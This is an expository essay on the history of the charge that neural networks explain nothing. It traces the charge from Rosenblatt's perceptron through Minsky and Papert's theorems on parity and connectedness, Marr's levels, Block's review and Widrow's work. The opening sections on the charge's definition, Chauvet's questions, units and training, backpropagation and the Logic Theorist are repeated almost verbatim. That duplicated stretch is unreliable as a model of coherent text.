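# The charge that neural networks explain nothing, and its effect on connectionist research

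## What it means to say that a neural network explains nothing

A neural network is a computing system made of many simple units with weighted connections between them. Its builders train it on examples instead of writing out rules for it. Using such networks to model or build intelligence is called connectionism. Since the 1960s, critics have objected that even a successful network yields no understanding. They argue that its builders may have a working machine and still not know how intelligence works, how the task gets done, or what the machine itself is doing. This explanatory-insight objection differs from the capability objection, which holds that networks cannot perform some task at all, or cannot perform it at any realistic size.

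People often fail to separate what a network can do from what they can learn from it. Chauvet (2018), in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate*, lists together the questions critics usually raise about current networks: whether their predictions can be trusted in real tasks, whether their abilities carry over to unfamiliar situations, and how much their results reveal about the world or human cognition. The first two questions mostly concern what a network can do, while the third concerns what people learn from it, and a network could do well on one count and badly on the other.

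### Units, weights and training

In the simplest networks, a unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by the weight on its connection, and adds up the results. If the sum exceeds the unit's threshold, the unit turns on and outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. An active input with a negative weight pushes the unit towards staying off. A hidden unit sits between input and output and gets its role from learning, not from a designer. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed a learning machine called the perceptron. Researchers usually study it as a set of fixed feature detectors feeding one layer of adjustable weights, so it has no hidden units in this sense.

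To train a network, the trainer presents an example, compares the network's output with the desired output, and changes the weights a little to reduce the difference. This is easy for an output unit, because the trainer knows what it should have done. For a long time the obstacle was training the hidden units, because nobody has specified their correct behavior.

Backpropagation is the method that removes it, by computing how much each weight contributed to the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, described two passes. The forward pass computes every unit's output, layer by layer. The backward pass starts from the errors at the output and works back, giving each hidden unit j an error signal

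δ_j = f′(net_j) × Σ_k δ_k w_kj

Here the sum runs over the units k that j feeds, w_kj is the weight from j to k, and f′(net_j) is the slope of j's response at its current total input. Each weight then changes in proportion to the product of the error signal of the unit it leads to and the output of the unit it comes from. A hard threshold has no usable slope, so the method needs units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

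Symbolic AI, the main rival, builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. An early example is the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon that searched for proofs in elementary logic. According to Chauvet, it soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. Its programmers had to know a good deal about proofs, and anyone who reads the code can find the rules in it. Someone who trains a neural network may know almost nothing about how to do the task, and I think the explanatory-insight objection gets most of its appeal from this contrast.

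## What it means to say that a neural network explains nothing

A neural network is a computing system made of many simple units with weighted connections between them. Its builders train it on examples instead of writing out rules for it. Using such networks to model or build intelligence is called connectionism. Since the 1960s, critics have objected that even a successful network yields no understanding. Its builders may have a working machine and still not know how intelligence works, how the task gets done, or what the machine itself is doing. This explanatory-insight objection differs from the capability objection, which holds that networks cannot perform some task at all, or cannot perform it at any realistic size.

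People often confuse how well a neural network performs with how much people learn from it. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) puts the questions that critics usually raise about current networks in a single list: whether anyone can trust the predictions in real tasks, whether the abilities carry over to unfamiliar situations, and how much the results reveal about the world or human cognition. The first two questions are mostly about performance, while the third is about what people learn from the network, and a network could perform well but teach people little, or the reverse.

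### Units, weights and training

In the simplest networks, a unit multiplies each input by the weight on its connection and adds up the results. If the sum exceeds the unit's threshold, the unit turns on and outputs 1. Otherwise it stays off and outputs 0. An active input with a negative weight pushes the unit towards staying off. A hidden unit sits between input and output, and its role is learned rather than assigned by a designer. The perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt proposed in 1957, has no hidden units in this sense, because researchers usually study it as fixed feature detectors feeding one layer of adjustable weights.

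To train a network, the trainer presents an example, compares the network's output with the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. This is easy for an output unit, because the trainer knows what its activation should have been, but harder for a hidden unit, because nobody has specified the correct activation.

Backpropagation gets round this by computing how much each weight contributed to the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, described two passes. The forward pass computes every unit's output, layer by layer. The backward pass starts from the errors at the output and works back, giving each hidden unit j an error signal

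δ_j = f′(net_j) × Σ_k δ_k w_kj

Here the sum runs over the units k that j feeds, w_kj is the weight from j to k, and f′(net_j) is the slope of j's response at its current total input. Each weight then changes in proportion to the error signal of the unit it leads to times the output of the unit it comes from. A hard threshold has no usable slope, so the method needs units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

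Symbolic AI, the main rival to connectionism, builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. An early example is the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon that searched for proofs in elementary logic. By Chauvet's account, it soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. Newell, Shaw and Simon had to know a good deal about proofs to write the program, and anyone who reads the code can find the rules in it. A person who trains a neural network, by contrast, may know almost nothing about how to do the task. This difference probably accounts for much of the appeal of the explanatory-insight objection.

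### A network small enough to check by hand

Exclusive-or is the task of turning on when exactly one of two inputs, x1 and x2, is on. No single threshold unit can do it, since each input's weight would have to exceed the threshold alone while their sum did not. Two hidden units are enough. Hidden unit h1 turns on if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5, and h2 turns on if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5. The output unit turns on if h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5.

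| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

So h1 stands for "at least one", h2 for "both", and the output for "at least one and not both", which is a complete account of the machine.

A designer chose these weights, but Rumelhart and colleagues also let networks learn the task, in one case with a single hidden unit and direct connections from input to output. After 558 sweeps through the four patterns, this network had settled on roughly a mirror image of the version they had drawn by hand. A patient reader can still follow how it worked, since the hidden unit came on when neither input was on, and then switched the output off.

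### Four versions of the objection

The opacity version of the charge is that nobody can read a network's learned weights as reasons or rules. This is false of the hand-built network in the table, but the matter is less simple for trained networks, even tiny ones. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or perfectly, then searched it exhaustively. They found 85 different sub-networks that each reproduced the behaviour without error, and on average about 536 consistent ways of labelling the units of each one as logic gates. Most of these explanations were incompatible with one another, and a trained network has no designer who could say which is right, as the hand-built one does. Méloux and colleagues allow that this ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants an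 explanation good enough for prediction and control, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what the network is actually doing.

Larger networks are harder to explain. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that researchers have every weight of an image classifier and can run any experiment on it, yet cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights. The same is true of language models. Researchers can measure and manipulate their internals at will, and the field of mechanistic interpretability looks for the internal variables and steps that produce their outputs, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as still "pre-paradigmatic", with many intriguing results and little agreement on a framework.

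The missing-theory version of the charge is that no theory predicts which tasks the method will handle, or at what size it will fail. Even exclusive-or supports it. Rumelhart and colleagues ran the problem hundreds of times and saw training get stuck on wrong answers twice, but they did not know how often to expect this. Their student Yves Chauvin varied the number of hidden units, H, and found that the number of presentations needed to learn the task was roughly 280 − 33 log₂H, up to about 40 units. This measurement is useful, but nobody had derived it from a theory, and it cannot be used to predict what will happen on the next problem. Reading every weight in a finished network does not help predict whether the same procedure will work elsewhere.

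Lillicrap and Kording take nearly the opposite view, that researchers do understand the method, because the code that defines and trains a network fits in a few pages, students can learn it, and people who know it can adapt it to new problems. This is a fair sense of "understand", but a weaker one than the critic has in mind, because people can use and adapt a method without knowing when it will fail.

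The cognitive version of the charge is that matching human behaviour does not explain why minds behave that way. One example of such behaviour is how people interpret words for "or". In *Do Languages Have Exclusive Disjunctions?*, Nicolae, Petrenco and colleagues (2024) showed speakers of five languages short picture stories in which a character guesses, for example, that a guest will bring a bouquet or balloons, and the guest then brings both. They asked participants whether the guess was right. With the plainest word for "or", the share answering "no" ranged from 20% in Romanian to 54% in Greek. With paired forms like "either … or", it was mostly between 60% and 75%. About four in five participants gave the same answer every time.

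The network in the table always turns off when both inputs are on, so it matches the people who say "no". Raising the threshold of h2 from 1.5 to 2.5 keeps h2 from ever turning on, and the network then matches the people who say "yes". Both fits are perfect, but neither explains why Greek and Romanian speakers differ. Linguists have a candidate explanation. On most accounts, "or" literally allows both, and listeners infer "but not both" by ruling out the stronger statement with "and" that the speaker could have made. That account rests on evidence about people, which inspecting the weights would not supply. So the cognitive version of the charge can be true of a network even when the opacity version is false.

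Failing to match human data is a different problem from explaining nothing. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* compares people learning to sort items into categories with ALCOVE, a model that learns by small successive corrections. People's competence jumps when they reach the standard for success, while ALCOVE's rises gradually. This counts against ALCOVE as a model of people, but the cognitive version of the charge would still apply to a model that reproduced the jump.

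The task version of the charge is that a system that learns its own features teaches researchers nothing about the problem it solves, such as vision or language. *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986) promotes learned features in its abstract, where hidden units "come to represent important features of the task domain". Critics reply that researchers learn nothing from the features a network has found. Exclusive-or is a small counterexample. Rumelhart and colleagues explained that the task is hard because the two input patterns that overlap least, both off and both on, require the same output, and that a hidden unit that detects when both inputs are on changes which patterns resemble which. This explains something about the problem itself, but it came from people analysing a case with four input patterns, and it is an open question how far anyone can do the same with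 photographs.

None of these versions of the charge implies the capability objection or follows from it. A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, yet its workings are transparent, and the proofs about single-layer machines provide a rigorous theory. Adding two hidden units answers the capability objection for this task but does not answer the cognitive version of the charge.

### Marr's levels

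From the late 1970s onwards, critics often expressed these complaints in terms borrowed from David Marr, a vision researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one has to understand any information-processing machine, and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

The level of computation covers what the machine does and why. A cash register adds, and it should add because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, a refund cancels a purchase, and the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles. Those constraints define addition. The level of algorithm covers how the machine adds, for instance with decimal digits and carrying. The level of implementation covers the physical or low-level realisation, in cogs or transistors.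 This last level matters for later disputes because defenders of symbolic AI would grant networks a role only at this level when they argued from systematicity. Systematicity is the way that being able to think "Mary loves Paul" comes with being able to think "Paul loves Mary".

Marr thought the level of computation mattered most, and that studying only neurons to understand perception was like studying only feathers to understand flight. The exclusive-or network illustrates this. Its weights and steps are in plain view, but extending it to three inputs also requires knowing what the network is for. If the task was "some but not all", the output should be on when two inputs are on, but if the task was "an odd number", it should be off. Both descriptions fit the four rows of the two-input table. Rumelhart and colleagues treated exclusive-or as the smallest case of the odd-number task, and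 their networks solved the larger cases with hidden units that counted active inputs.

Marr also made the missing-theory complaint, in almost the same words, about symbolic AI. He wrote that symbolic programmers had too long mistaken a program that performed a task for a theory of the task, and that often the only way to find out whether a program would handle a case was to run it. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had already distinguished Type 1 problems, which have a clean underlying theory, from Type 2 problems, whose only solution is a mass of interacting processes. He remarked of a Type 2 program that "its only possible virtue might be that it works", and gave protein folding as a likely Type 2 problem.

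If vision or language is a Type 1 problem, a network that merely performs the task may obscure the theory that researchers should have been looking for. If it is Type 2, there may be no compact theory to find, and it is unfair to blame the network for not supplying one. Lillicrap and Kording lean towards the second possibility for broad human-like skills. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well, and knowledge of the everyday world looks even harder to compress. Marr warned, however, that failure to find a Type 1 theory never shows that none exists.

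### What would count as influence

Whether the objection is sound is a separate question from whether it affected research. To show that it did, a historian has to find evidence that it was among the reasons people had for funding work, accepting papers or choosing their own topics. The historian also has to separate its effect from that of other reasons, such as doubts about what networks could do, slow machines, scarce data, or the lack of a way to train hidden units. A critic's published complaint is not enough to establish either the influence or its separate effect.

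In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) takes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie the advice to ask why people found a technical reason compelling when they could, in principle, have challenged it. He then argues that the winning side's technical superiority is a result of the controversy's ending and so cannot be its cause. MacKenzie's question is useful even without that stronger claim, especially here, because symbolic programs were open to some of the same charges as networks. If a funder rejected networks for lacking a theory but funded symbolic programs that also lacked one, the lack of a theory was probably not the deciding reason.

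The test will miss some real influence, since people do not always record their reasons or even know them. Marr thought that when leading neurophysiologists drifted away from their earlier work in the 1970s, their reasoning "was never made explicit and was probably largely unconscious". His own reasons are better documented. In 1969 he had published a theory of the cerebellum as a memory device that learns motor skills, in which each main output cell could learn over 200 patterns. He came to find the theory disappointing, even if it was correct, because it gave no idea of how to program a mechanical arm. He moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory partly because he was dissatisfied with this kind of explanation. He thought the theory might well be true, so doubts about whether the mechanism could work do not explain the move. But he also mentions that the laboratory had assembled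 people and a powerful computer to work on such questions, and he does not say whether he would have gone without them.

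## The perceptron and the demand for a theory, 1958–1969

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, designed the perceptron to answer questions about brains. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) begins with three: how an organism senses information about the world, in what form it stores that information, and how the stored information affects recognition and behaviour. Rosenblatt left the first to sensory physiology. For the second, he wanted a mechanism that would explain a result of Karl Lashley's. Lashley had removed pieces of rats' brains and found that memory loss depended more on how much he removed than on where. A perceptron's memory is similarly spread out, because each correction changes many weights a little.

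### The machine and its learning rule

A basic perceptron has three layers. Sensory units react to a picture. Each association unit is a fixed feature detector that takes signals from some of the sensory units, which the builder usually picks at random. Adjustable weights connect the association units to the response units, which give the answer.

The Mark I, the version that Rosenblatt's group built in hardware, had 400 photocells in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 association units and 8 response units. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron* describes its adjustable weights as motor-driven potentiometers, which are variable resistors like volume knobs. A large patch-panel held the connections. Rosenblatt (1962) called both arrangements "intolerable solutions for very large systems" in *Principles of Neurodynamics*.

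The learning rule is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose three association units feed one response unit through weights of 2, 1 and −3, and the response unit turns on if the sum exceeds 0. Picture A activates the first and third association units and should turn the response unit on, but the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so the response unit stays off. The trainer therefore adds 1 to the weights of the two active association units, which makes the weights 3, 1 and −2. The sum for picture A is now 3 − 2 = 1, so the response unit turns on. If the response unit had wrongly turned on, the trainer would have subtracted 1 from the active units' weights instead.

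A correction for one picture can spoil the answer for another. Suppose picture B activates all three association units and should leave the response unit off. The correction raises its sum from 0, which was correct, to 2. If the trainer keeps alternating between the two pictures, four more corrections produce weights of 3, −1 and −2, which give the right answer for both pictures.

Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights gives the right answer for every picture, the procedure will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. This holds whatever the starting weights and the order of the pictures, as long as every picture keeps coming back. The theorem does not help decide whether such a set of weights exists, and Minsky and Papert later based their case on that gap.

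The project had critics well before then. In his 1962 preface Rosenblatt gave three reasons for the hostility since 1957. His first reports had lacked mathematical rigour. The newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds" when the programme became public in 1958, and he quoted an Oklahoma headline, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". The Office of Naval Research was funding the work. The third reason, which he thought most significant, was that people had mistaken the perceptron for an engineering project. He insisted that it was "first and foremost a brain model", useful for finding out what physical conditions give rise to psychological properties, and that it was at least simple enough to analyse. He saw explanation, rather than a working machine, as the main thing the perceptron had to offer.

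### What Rosenblatt thought was missing

Rosenblatt also showed that a large enough three-layer perceptron, the simplest of his machines, could in principle learn to reproduce the behaviour of any digital computer, but he acknowledged that this was useless. The trainer would have to present every possible program and its data as a separate example. If one of the trillions of possible programs were missing from the training, the perceptron would probably get it wrong, because it would have learned the computer's behaviour without acquiring "the computer's logic".

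In his example of adding a million digits, a three-layer perceptron would need to represent every possible sequence of those digits, and the number of sequences is a 1 followed by a million zeros. A person who adds one digit at a time and remembers only the running total needs about 100 million states, because there are ten million possible totals and ten possible next digits for each. Vision has the same problem. A perceptron that has learned to tell circles from triangles in the lower half of its visual field cannot do so in the upper half.

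Rosenblatt listed five deficiencies of three-layer machines: they could be too large, learn too slowly, depend too much on an outside trainer, generalise badly, and fail to pick out the important parts of a complicated scene. He thought the last two caused most of the trouble with size and speed. He also thought that adding layers, or connecting the association units to one another, could largely remove the first four. One four-layer design learned from images of moving objects which pictures were alike, without a trainer. But he did not know whether any of his designs could separate a scene into objects.

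At the end of the book he set out fifteen problems for future work, three of which matter for what followed. One was to find the probability that a perceptron of a given kind has a solution to a given problem. Another was to find an efficient way to train connections before the last layer. A third was the recognition of abstract relations, including topological ones, such as whether a figure is in one piece.

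Rosenblatt had made a start on the second of these with what he called a "back-propagating error correction procedure". It works backwards from an error in a response unit. If an association unit is on and is contributing to the error, the procedure tries, with some probability, to turn it off; if the unit is off and would have helped, it tries, with a different probability, to turn it on. Rosenblatt explained the need for randomness with an example in which two association units start out identical. Any deterministic rule that uses only local information must correct them identically, so they can never take on the different roles that the task requires.

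Rosenblatt proved that the random procedure eventually finds a solution if one exists, provided that the weights into the response units stay within bounds. In simulations with only 20 association units, it helped machines learn to tell horizontal from vertical bars. The procedure left each correction partly to chance, whereas the backpropagation of the 1980s calculates it. Rosenblatt admitted that he had "no quantitative theory" of how such machines perform, and later in the book he doubted that a local rule could train the earlier connections efficiently.

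### Why Minsky and Papert restricted the machine

Rosenblatt had cited Marvin Minsky, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 1962 as a voice of "the loyal opposition". In *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert (1967) pointed to a gap in the learning theorem. The theorem guaranteed that a perceptron would find the right weights for any task it could perform, but they could find nothing in the large perceptron literature about which tasks those were. The criticism was a little harsh, since Rosenblatt had worked out abstract conditions for a solution to exist. But he had not connected them with the geometry of pictures, and his own list of open problems suggests that he knew a good deal was missing.

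Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, turned this work into a book. They defined a perceptron as a device that computes a yes-or-no property of a picture, which they called a predicate, by weighing evidence from a set of detectors. Each detector φ looks at the picture X and outputs 0 or 1. The machine answers "yes" exactly when

Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ

where α_φ is the weight of detector φ and θ is the threshold. They then had to decide what the detectors could be. "If we do not make restrictions, we do not get a theory," they wrote, and the reason is easy to see. If a detector can be anything at all, one of them can simply compute the whole answer, and the rest of the machine need only pass it on. Every task is then within the perceptron's scope, but nobody has learned anything about perceptrons or about the task.

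The most fruitful restriction limited how many points of the picture each detector could depend on. The order of a predicate is the smallest number k for which a perceptron can compute it using as many detectors as needed, each depending on at most k points.

Order is often counterintuitive. "More than ten points are black" has order 1, since the machine only has to count. Convexity has order 3. A figure is not convex if a white point lies on the straight line between two black points, so one detector for each such triple is enough, and the machine answers "yes" if none of them turns on. "Exactly M points are black" has order 2, though it might seem to require a view of the whole picture. If n points are black, n single-point detectors and n(n − 1)/2 pair detectors turn on, and the weights can combine these counts into −(n − M)², which reaches 0 only when n equals M.

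### Why parity needs a view of everything

The parity task is to decide whether the number of active inputs is odd. With two inputs, it is the exclusive-or task, which has order 2. With three inputs, it has order 3, so at least one detector must receive all three. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of parity always equals the number of inputs.

Suppose that detectors looking at one or two inputs were enough. Anything that a detector can compute from two inputs is a combination of a constant, the two inputs and their product, so the whole machine comes down to checking whether

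a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + b₁₃x₁x₃ + b₂₃x₂x₃ > θ

Each x is 1 if that input is active and 0 if not. Parity depends only on how many inputs are active, so the machine still gives the right answers when its three inputs are shuffled. There are six ways to order them, and each gives a formula that works. The average of the six formulas also works, because if the left side exceeds θ in all six, so does the average, and the same is true if it falls short of θ. In the averaged formula, each single weight is a, the mean of the original three single weights, and each pair weight is b, the mean of the original three pair weights.

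This makes the formula much simpler. If n inputs are active, then n of the single terms and n(n − 1)/2 of the pair terms equal 1, so the left side minus the threshold is

P(n) = an + bn(n − 1)/2 − θ

For the machine to compute parity, P has to be negative at n = 0, positive at 1, negative at 2 and positive at 3, so it has to change sign three times. (If P is exactly 0 where the answer should be "no", a tiny increase in θ makes it negative without changing the other answers.) But P is a quadratic, which can cross zero at most twice, so no such weights exist.

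Adding a detector for all three inputs at once introduces a cubic term, which removes the obstacle. With weights of 1 for single inputs, −2 for pairs and 4 for the triple, the sum is 0 when no inputs are on, 1 when one is on, 0 when two are on and 1 when all three are on. Any threshold between 0 and 1 then gives the right answers.

| Active inputs | Active pairs | Active triples | Weighted sum | Odd? |
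| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | no |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 − 6 + 4 = 1 | yes |

The same argument works for any number of inputs. With 400, as in the Mark I, P must change sign 400 times, so some detector must cover all 400. The weights in the table also double with each extra input that a detector covers, so for 400 inputs the largest would be about 10¹²⁰ times the smallest, and no motor could set a potentiometer that finely. Minsky and Papert showed that detectors of this kind, which turn on when every point in some group is active, need weights that grow this way to compute parity, and that storing the weights would take more information than storing the whole list of patterns.

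### Connectedness

People are more likely to want a vision machine that can tell whether a figure is in one piece than one that can compute parity. Minsky and Papert's best-known preview of their results is about machines whose detectors each cover only a small region. The proof compares four figures, which can each consist of three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short vertical piece joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar.

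If both short pieces join the middle bar to the top one, the bottom bar is loose and the figure is disconnected. The machine's weighted sum for this figure, minus the threshold, is S, which must not be positive. Moving only the left piece down connects the figure, so the sum must rise by an amount a that makes S + a positive. Moving only the right piece down also connects it, so the sum must rise by an amount b that makes S + b positive. If both pieces move down, the top bar comes loose and the figure is disconnected. But because no detector is wide enough to cover both ends, the sum changes by a + b, and S + a + b is even larger, so the machine wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

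The problem remains even if detectors can pick their points from anywhere in the picture. In a picture whose odd rows are solid black and whose even rows have few or no black squares, the figure is connected only if each even row contains at least one black square to bridge the gap. Minsky and Papert proved that checking for at least one black square in each of m rows has order m if each row is 4m² squares long. So the order of connectedness grows without limit as the picture gets larger. They found that on a grid of 100 by 100 squares whose opposite edges join, some detectors would have to look at many hundreds of points.

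A machine that works one step at a time can test for connectedness much more easily. Minsky and Papert described one that traces the boundaries in a picture and needs little more than 2 log₂ R squares of memory tape for a picture of R squares, or about 27 for a 100-by-100 grid. Connectedness is therefore hard for a machine that collects many pieces of evidence independently and then combines them by a vote, but not for machines in general. This seems a gain in understanding of both the perceptron and the task, and it came from proofs about the machine rather than from building one.

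The theorems mostly did not apply to multilayer networks, and Minsky and Papert knew that such networks could do better. In 1967 they discussed a machine proposed by Augusto Gamba, in which each detector is itself a threshold unit that can take input from the whole picture. This is in effect a network with a hidden layer, and it can easily compute parity. For three inputs, let h₁ turn on if at least one input is active, h₂ if at least two are, and h₃ if all three are. The output h₁ − h₂ + h₃ is then 1 if an odd number of inputs are active and 0 otherwise. Minsky and Papert thought connectedness would still need an exponential number of units. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a university course page, lists as a common misreading of the 1969 book the belief that it proved neural networks unable to compute exclusive-or. The book's proofs do not imply this, and Minsky and Papert had already published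 their discussion of Gamba's machine, which can compute exclusive-or because it is parity for two inputs.

### The demand for an explanation

These results all concern what perceptrons can and cannot do, but Minsky and Papert gave another motive for the work. By their account, as many as a hundred groups had experimented with Rosenblatt's schemes, and the results were "generally disappointing, and the explanations inconclusive". The machines did well on very simple problems but got much worse as the problems became harder, and larger machines or longer runs usually did not help much. Nobody had a theory that could predict which tasks the machines would succeed at. This is the missing-theory version of the objection, and it would have been fair even if the experiments had gone better.

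Minsky and Papert also objected to the idea, which they thought was part of the perceptron's appeal, that a trained machine holds its knowledge "distributed throughout" the network rather than in any particular place. They suspected that when a machine succeeded, a fairly small part of it was responsible. They admitted to "a somewhat therapeutic compulsion" to dispel what they feared was a "holistic" or "Gestalt" misconception, which had already troubled biology and psychology and now threatened engineering and artificial intelligence. They seem to have meant the belief that the whole network does something that nobody could explain through its parts.

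Minsky and Papert suspected that a small part of the network deserved the credit for a perceptron's successes. This was aimed fairly directly at Rosenblatt, who had begun with Lashley's evidence for distributed memory. It was also the least supported part of their case. Their theorems concern what a perceptron could compute with the best possible weights, not how a trained perceptron divides up its work, so they neither confirm nor refute the suspicion. Testing it would have required examining how the parts of trained machines contributed to the results.

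Their complaint about learning had better support. They said that citing the convergence theorem as assurance that a perceptron will learn was "vacuous", because a practical machine has only finitely many settings and could find the right one by trying them all. They argued that the important question was how much faster a perceptron learns than by such a search, and they gave cases in which the learning time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the picture. When Rosenblatt introduced his back-propagating procedure, he had also remarked that changing every weight at random would reach a solution in finite time, and he relied on simulations to show that his own method was quicker.

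In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert did not reject learning machines as such. They thought learning at a useful speed requires a good deal of prior structure, and that a perceptron whose detectors suited its task could improve with practice. Their example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted the weights of features that suited the game. They even thought the "solemn experts" who complained about exaggerated claims for the early machines had been more wrong than the enthusiasts. But they also dismissed most of the existing writing on perceptrons as "without scientific value", so perceptron researchers understandably felt attacked.

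Minsky and Papert also wanted a better theory of ordinary computing. "We know shamefully little about our computers," they wrote near the start of *Perceptrons*, and they gave the example of solving linear equations. Every computer scientist "knew" roughly how many multiplications this required, but nobody could begin to prove it. In the same year, Volker Strassen showed that the usual method was not the best, so the accepted figure was wrong. Since Minsky and Papert asked for theory in ordinary computing too, and did much of the work on perceptrons themselves, it is hard to see their demand as a mere pretext for attacking a rival.

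### A judgment without a proof

In the last chapter of the book, Minsky and Papert discussed machines with more layers, in a passage that the quotation site Quotewise reproduces. They observed that multilayer machines with loops raise all the questions of the general theory of automata, and that machines without loops but with a limit on order at each layer can compute only predicates of finite order. They added that "the monster of vacuous generality once more raises its head" if a designer rules out loops but restricts nothing else.

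The second observation is about what a network can compute, but it is weaker than it may sound, because a finite order can still be large enough for many practical purposes. If each unit can draw on at most 30 units in the layer below, a unit in the second layer can depend on 900 points of the picture, and one in the third layer on 27,000.

The third repeats the argument for restricting the detectors, which is about explanation. If a class of machines can compute anything, a mathematician has no limits to prove about it. Mathematicians therefore have a good reason to leave unrestricted networks alone for the time being, but this is a poor reason to think that the networks will not work. A machine, such as a general-purpose computer, can be useful without belonging to a class that has interesting limits.

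Minsky and Papert then wrote that the virtues of the simple perceptron, such as its linearity and its learning theorem, might well not carry over to machines with many layers, and stated their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". They called explaining or rejecting this judgment an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem for multilayer machines. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the judgment the greatest mistake of its kind "in the history of modern technology". It was badly wrong as a forecast about useful machines.

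The word "sterile" is less clearly wrong as a forecast about theory. Backpropagation made multilayer networks trainable but did not supply the kind of theorem that Minsky and Papert had in mind. Even on exclusive-or, Rumelhart and colleagues could not predict how often training would get stuck. "Sterile" was a forecast about both the theory and the machines, and a reader who accepted it about the theory could easily take that as a reason to give up on the machines.

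### Block's reply

H. D. Block, a mathematician at Cornell, reviewed Minsky and Papert's book in 1970. He was hardly neutral, since Rosenblatt had said in his 1962 preface that Block's contributions to several chapters deserved co-authorship. Block objected mainly to the book's use of the word "perceptron". According to *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017), Minsky and Papert had taken the word from Rosenblatt and applied it to a much simplified version of what practitioners meant by it. Rosenblatt's perceptrons could have feedback loops and several layers of association units, and could be coupled to one another.

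Block was right about this. Rosenblatt had devoted whole parts of his book to such machines. In 1962 Block, Bruce Knight and Rosenblatt published an analysis of a four-layer design, which Kesten (1963) refined in *A Note on Probabilistic Convergence in Adaptive Four-Layer Perceptrons*. It was therefore a mistake to treat the theorems of 1969 as a judgement on Rosenblatt's whole programme. Minsky and Papert had stated their definition openly, but they made this mistake easy by keeping the name "perceptron".

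Block also questioned the choice of tasks. People cannot see whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, and they can hardly tell by looking which of the two spiral patterns on the book's cover is connected. This is a strong point for Rosenblatt's purposes, because a model of the brain ought to fail where people fail. It carries less weight against Minsky and Papert, who said they were not proposing their machines as models of the brain and wanted to know what kinds of computation different tasks require. People can also settle whether a spiral is connected by tracing it with a finger, one step at a time, which is roughly what one would expect from the theory.

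Neither point answers the demand for a theory. Real perceptrons had more layers, so the proofs did not cover them, but that does not show which tasks they could learn or how large they would have to be. Rosenblatt had acknowledged this problem himself. He wrote that the generality of his equations for four-layer and cross-connected machines "is reflected in the obscurity of their implications", except in the few cases he had worked out in full. This is close to what Minsky and Papert meant by vacuous generality, and he published it seven years before their criticism.

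## Why perceptron research shrank, 1962–1980

By the time Block's review of *Perceptrons* appeared in 1970, two of the three main American groups working on neural networks had stopped, leaving only Rosenblatt's at Cornell. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had turned to adaptive filters around 1965 or 1966. The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had turned to robotics when its funding ran out in 1966. Olazaran later interviewed members of both Californian groups and officials who had funded Rosenblatt, and asked them why.

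### Widrow's group

Widrow built his networks from adalines, single units with adjustable weights. He and his student Marcian Hoff trained the adaline with a rule called LMS, which changes the weights in proportion to the gap between the weighted sum and the desired output. For harder tasks, the group combined several adalines into a "madaline", in which a fixed device outputs the majority's answer.

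The fixed vote made training manageable. Suppose five adalines have weighted sums of 0.9, 0.4, −0.2, −0.8 and −1.5, and each votes +1 if its sum is positive and −1 if negative. The majority answer is −1. If the right answer is +1, one vote has to change, so the trainer corrects the third adaline, whose sum is closest to zero.

This is much harder if the weights on the votes are adjustable too, because a wrong answer may come from a wrong vote or a wrong weight. In 1962 Widrow described a procedure that tried changes to the first layer and adjusted the second only if none of them worked. He reported some success with three adalines feeding a fourth, but had no guarantee that the procedure would work in general. He told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general rule, and he thought this was probably why he had stopped working on neural networks.

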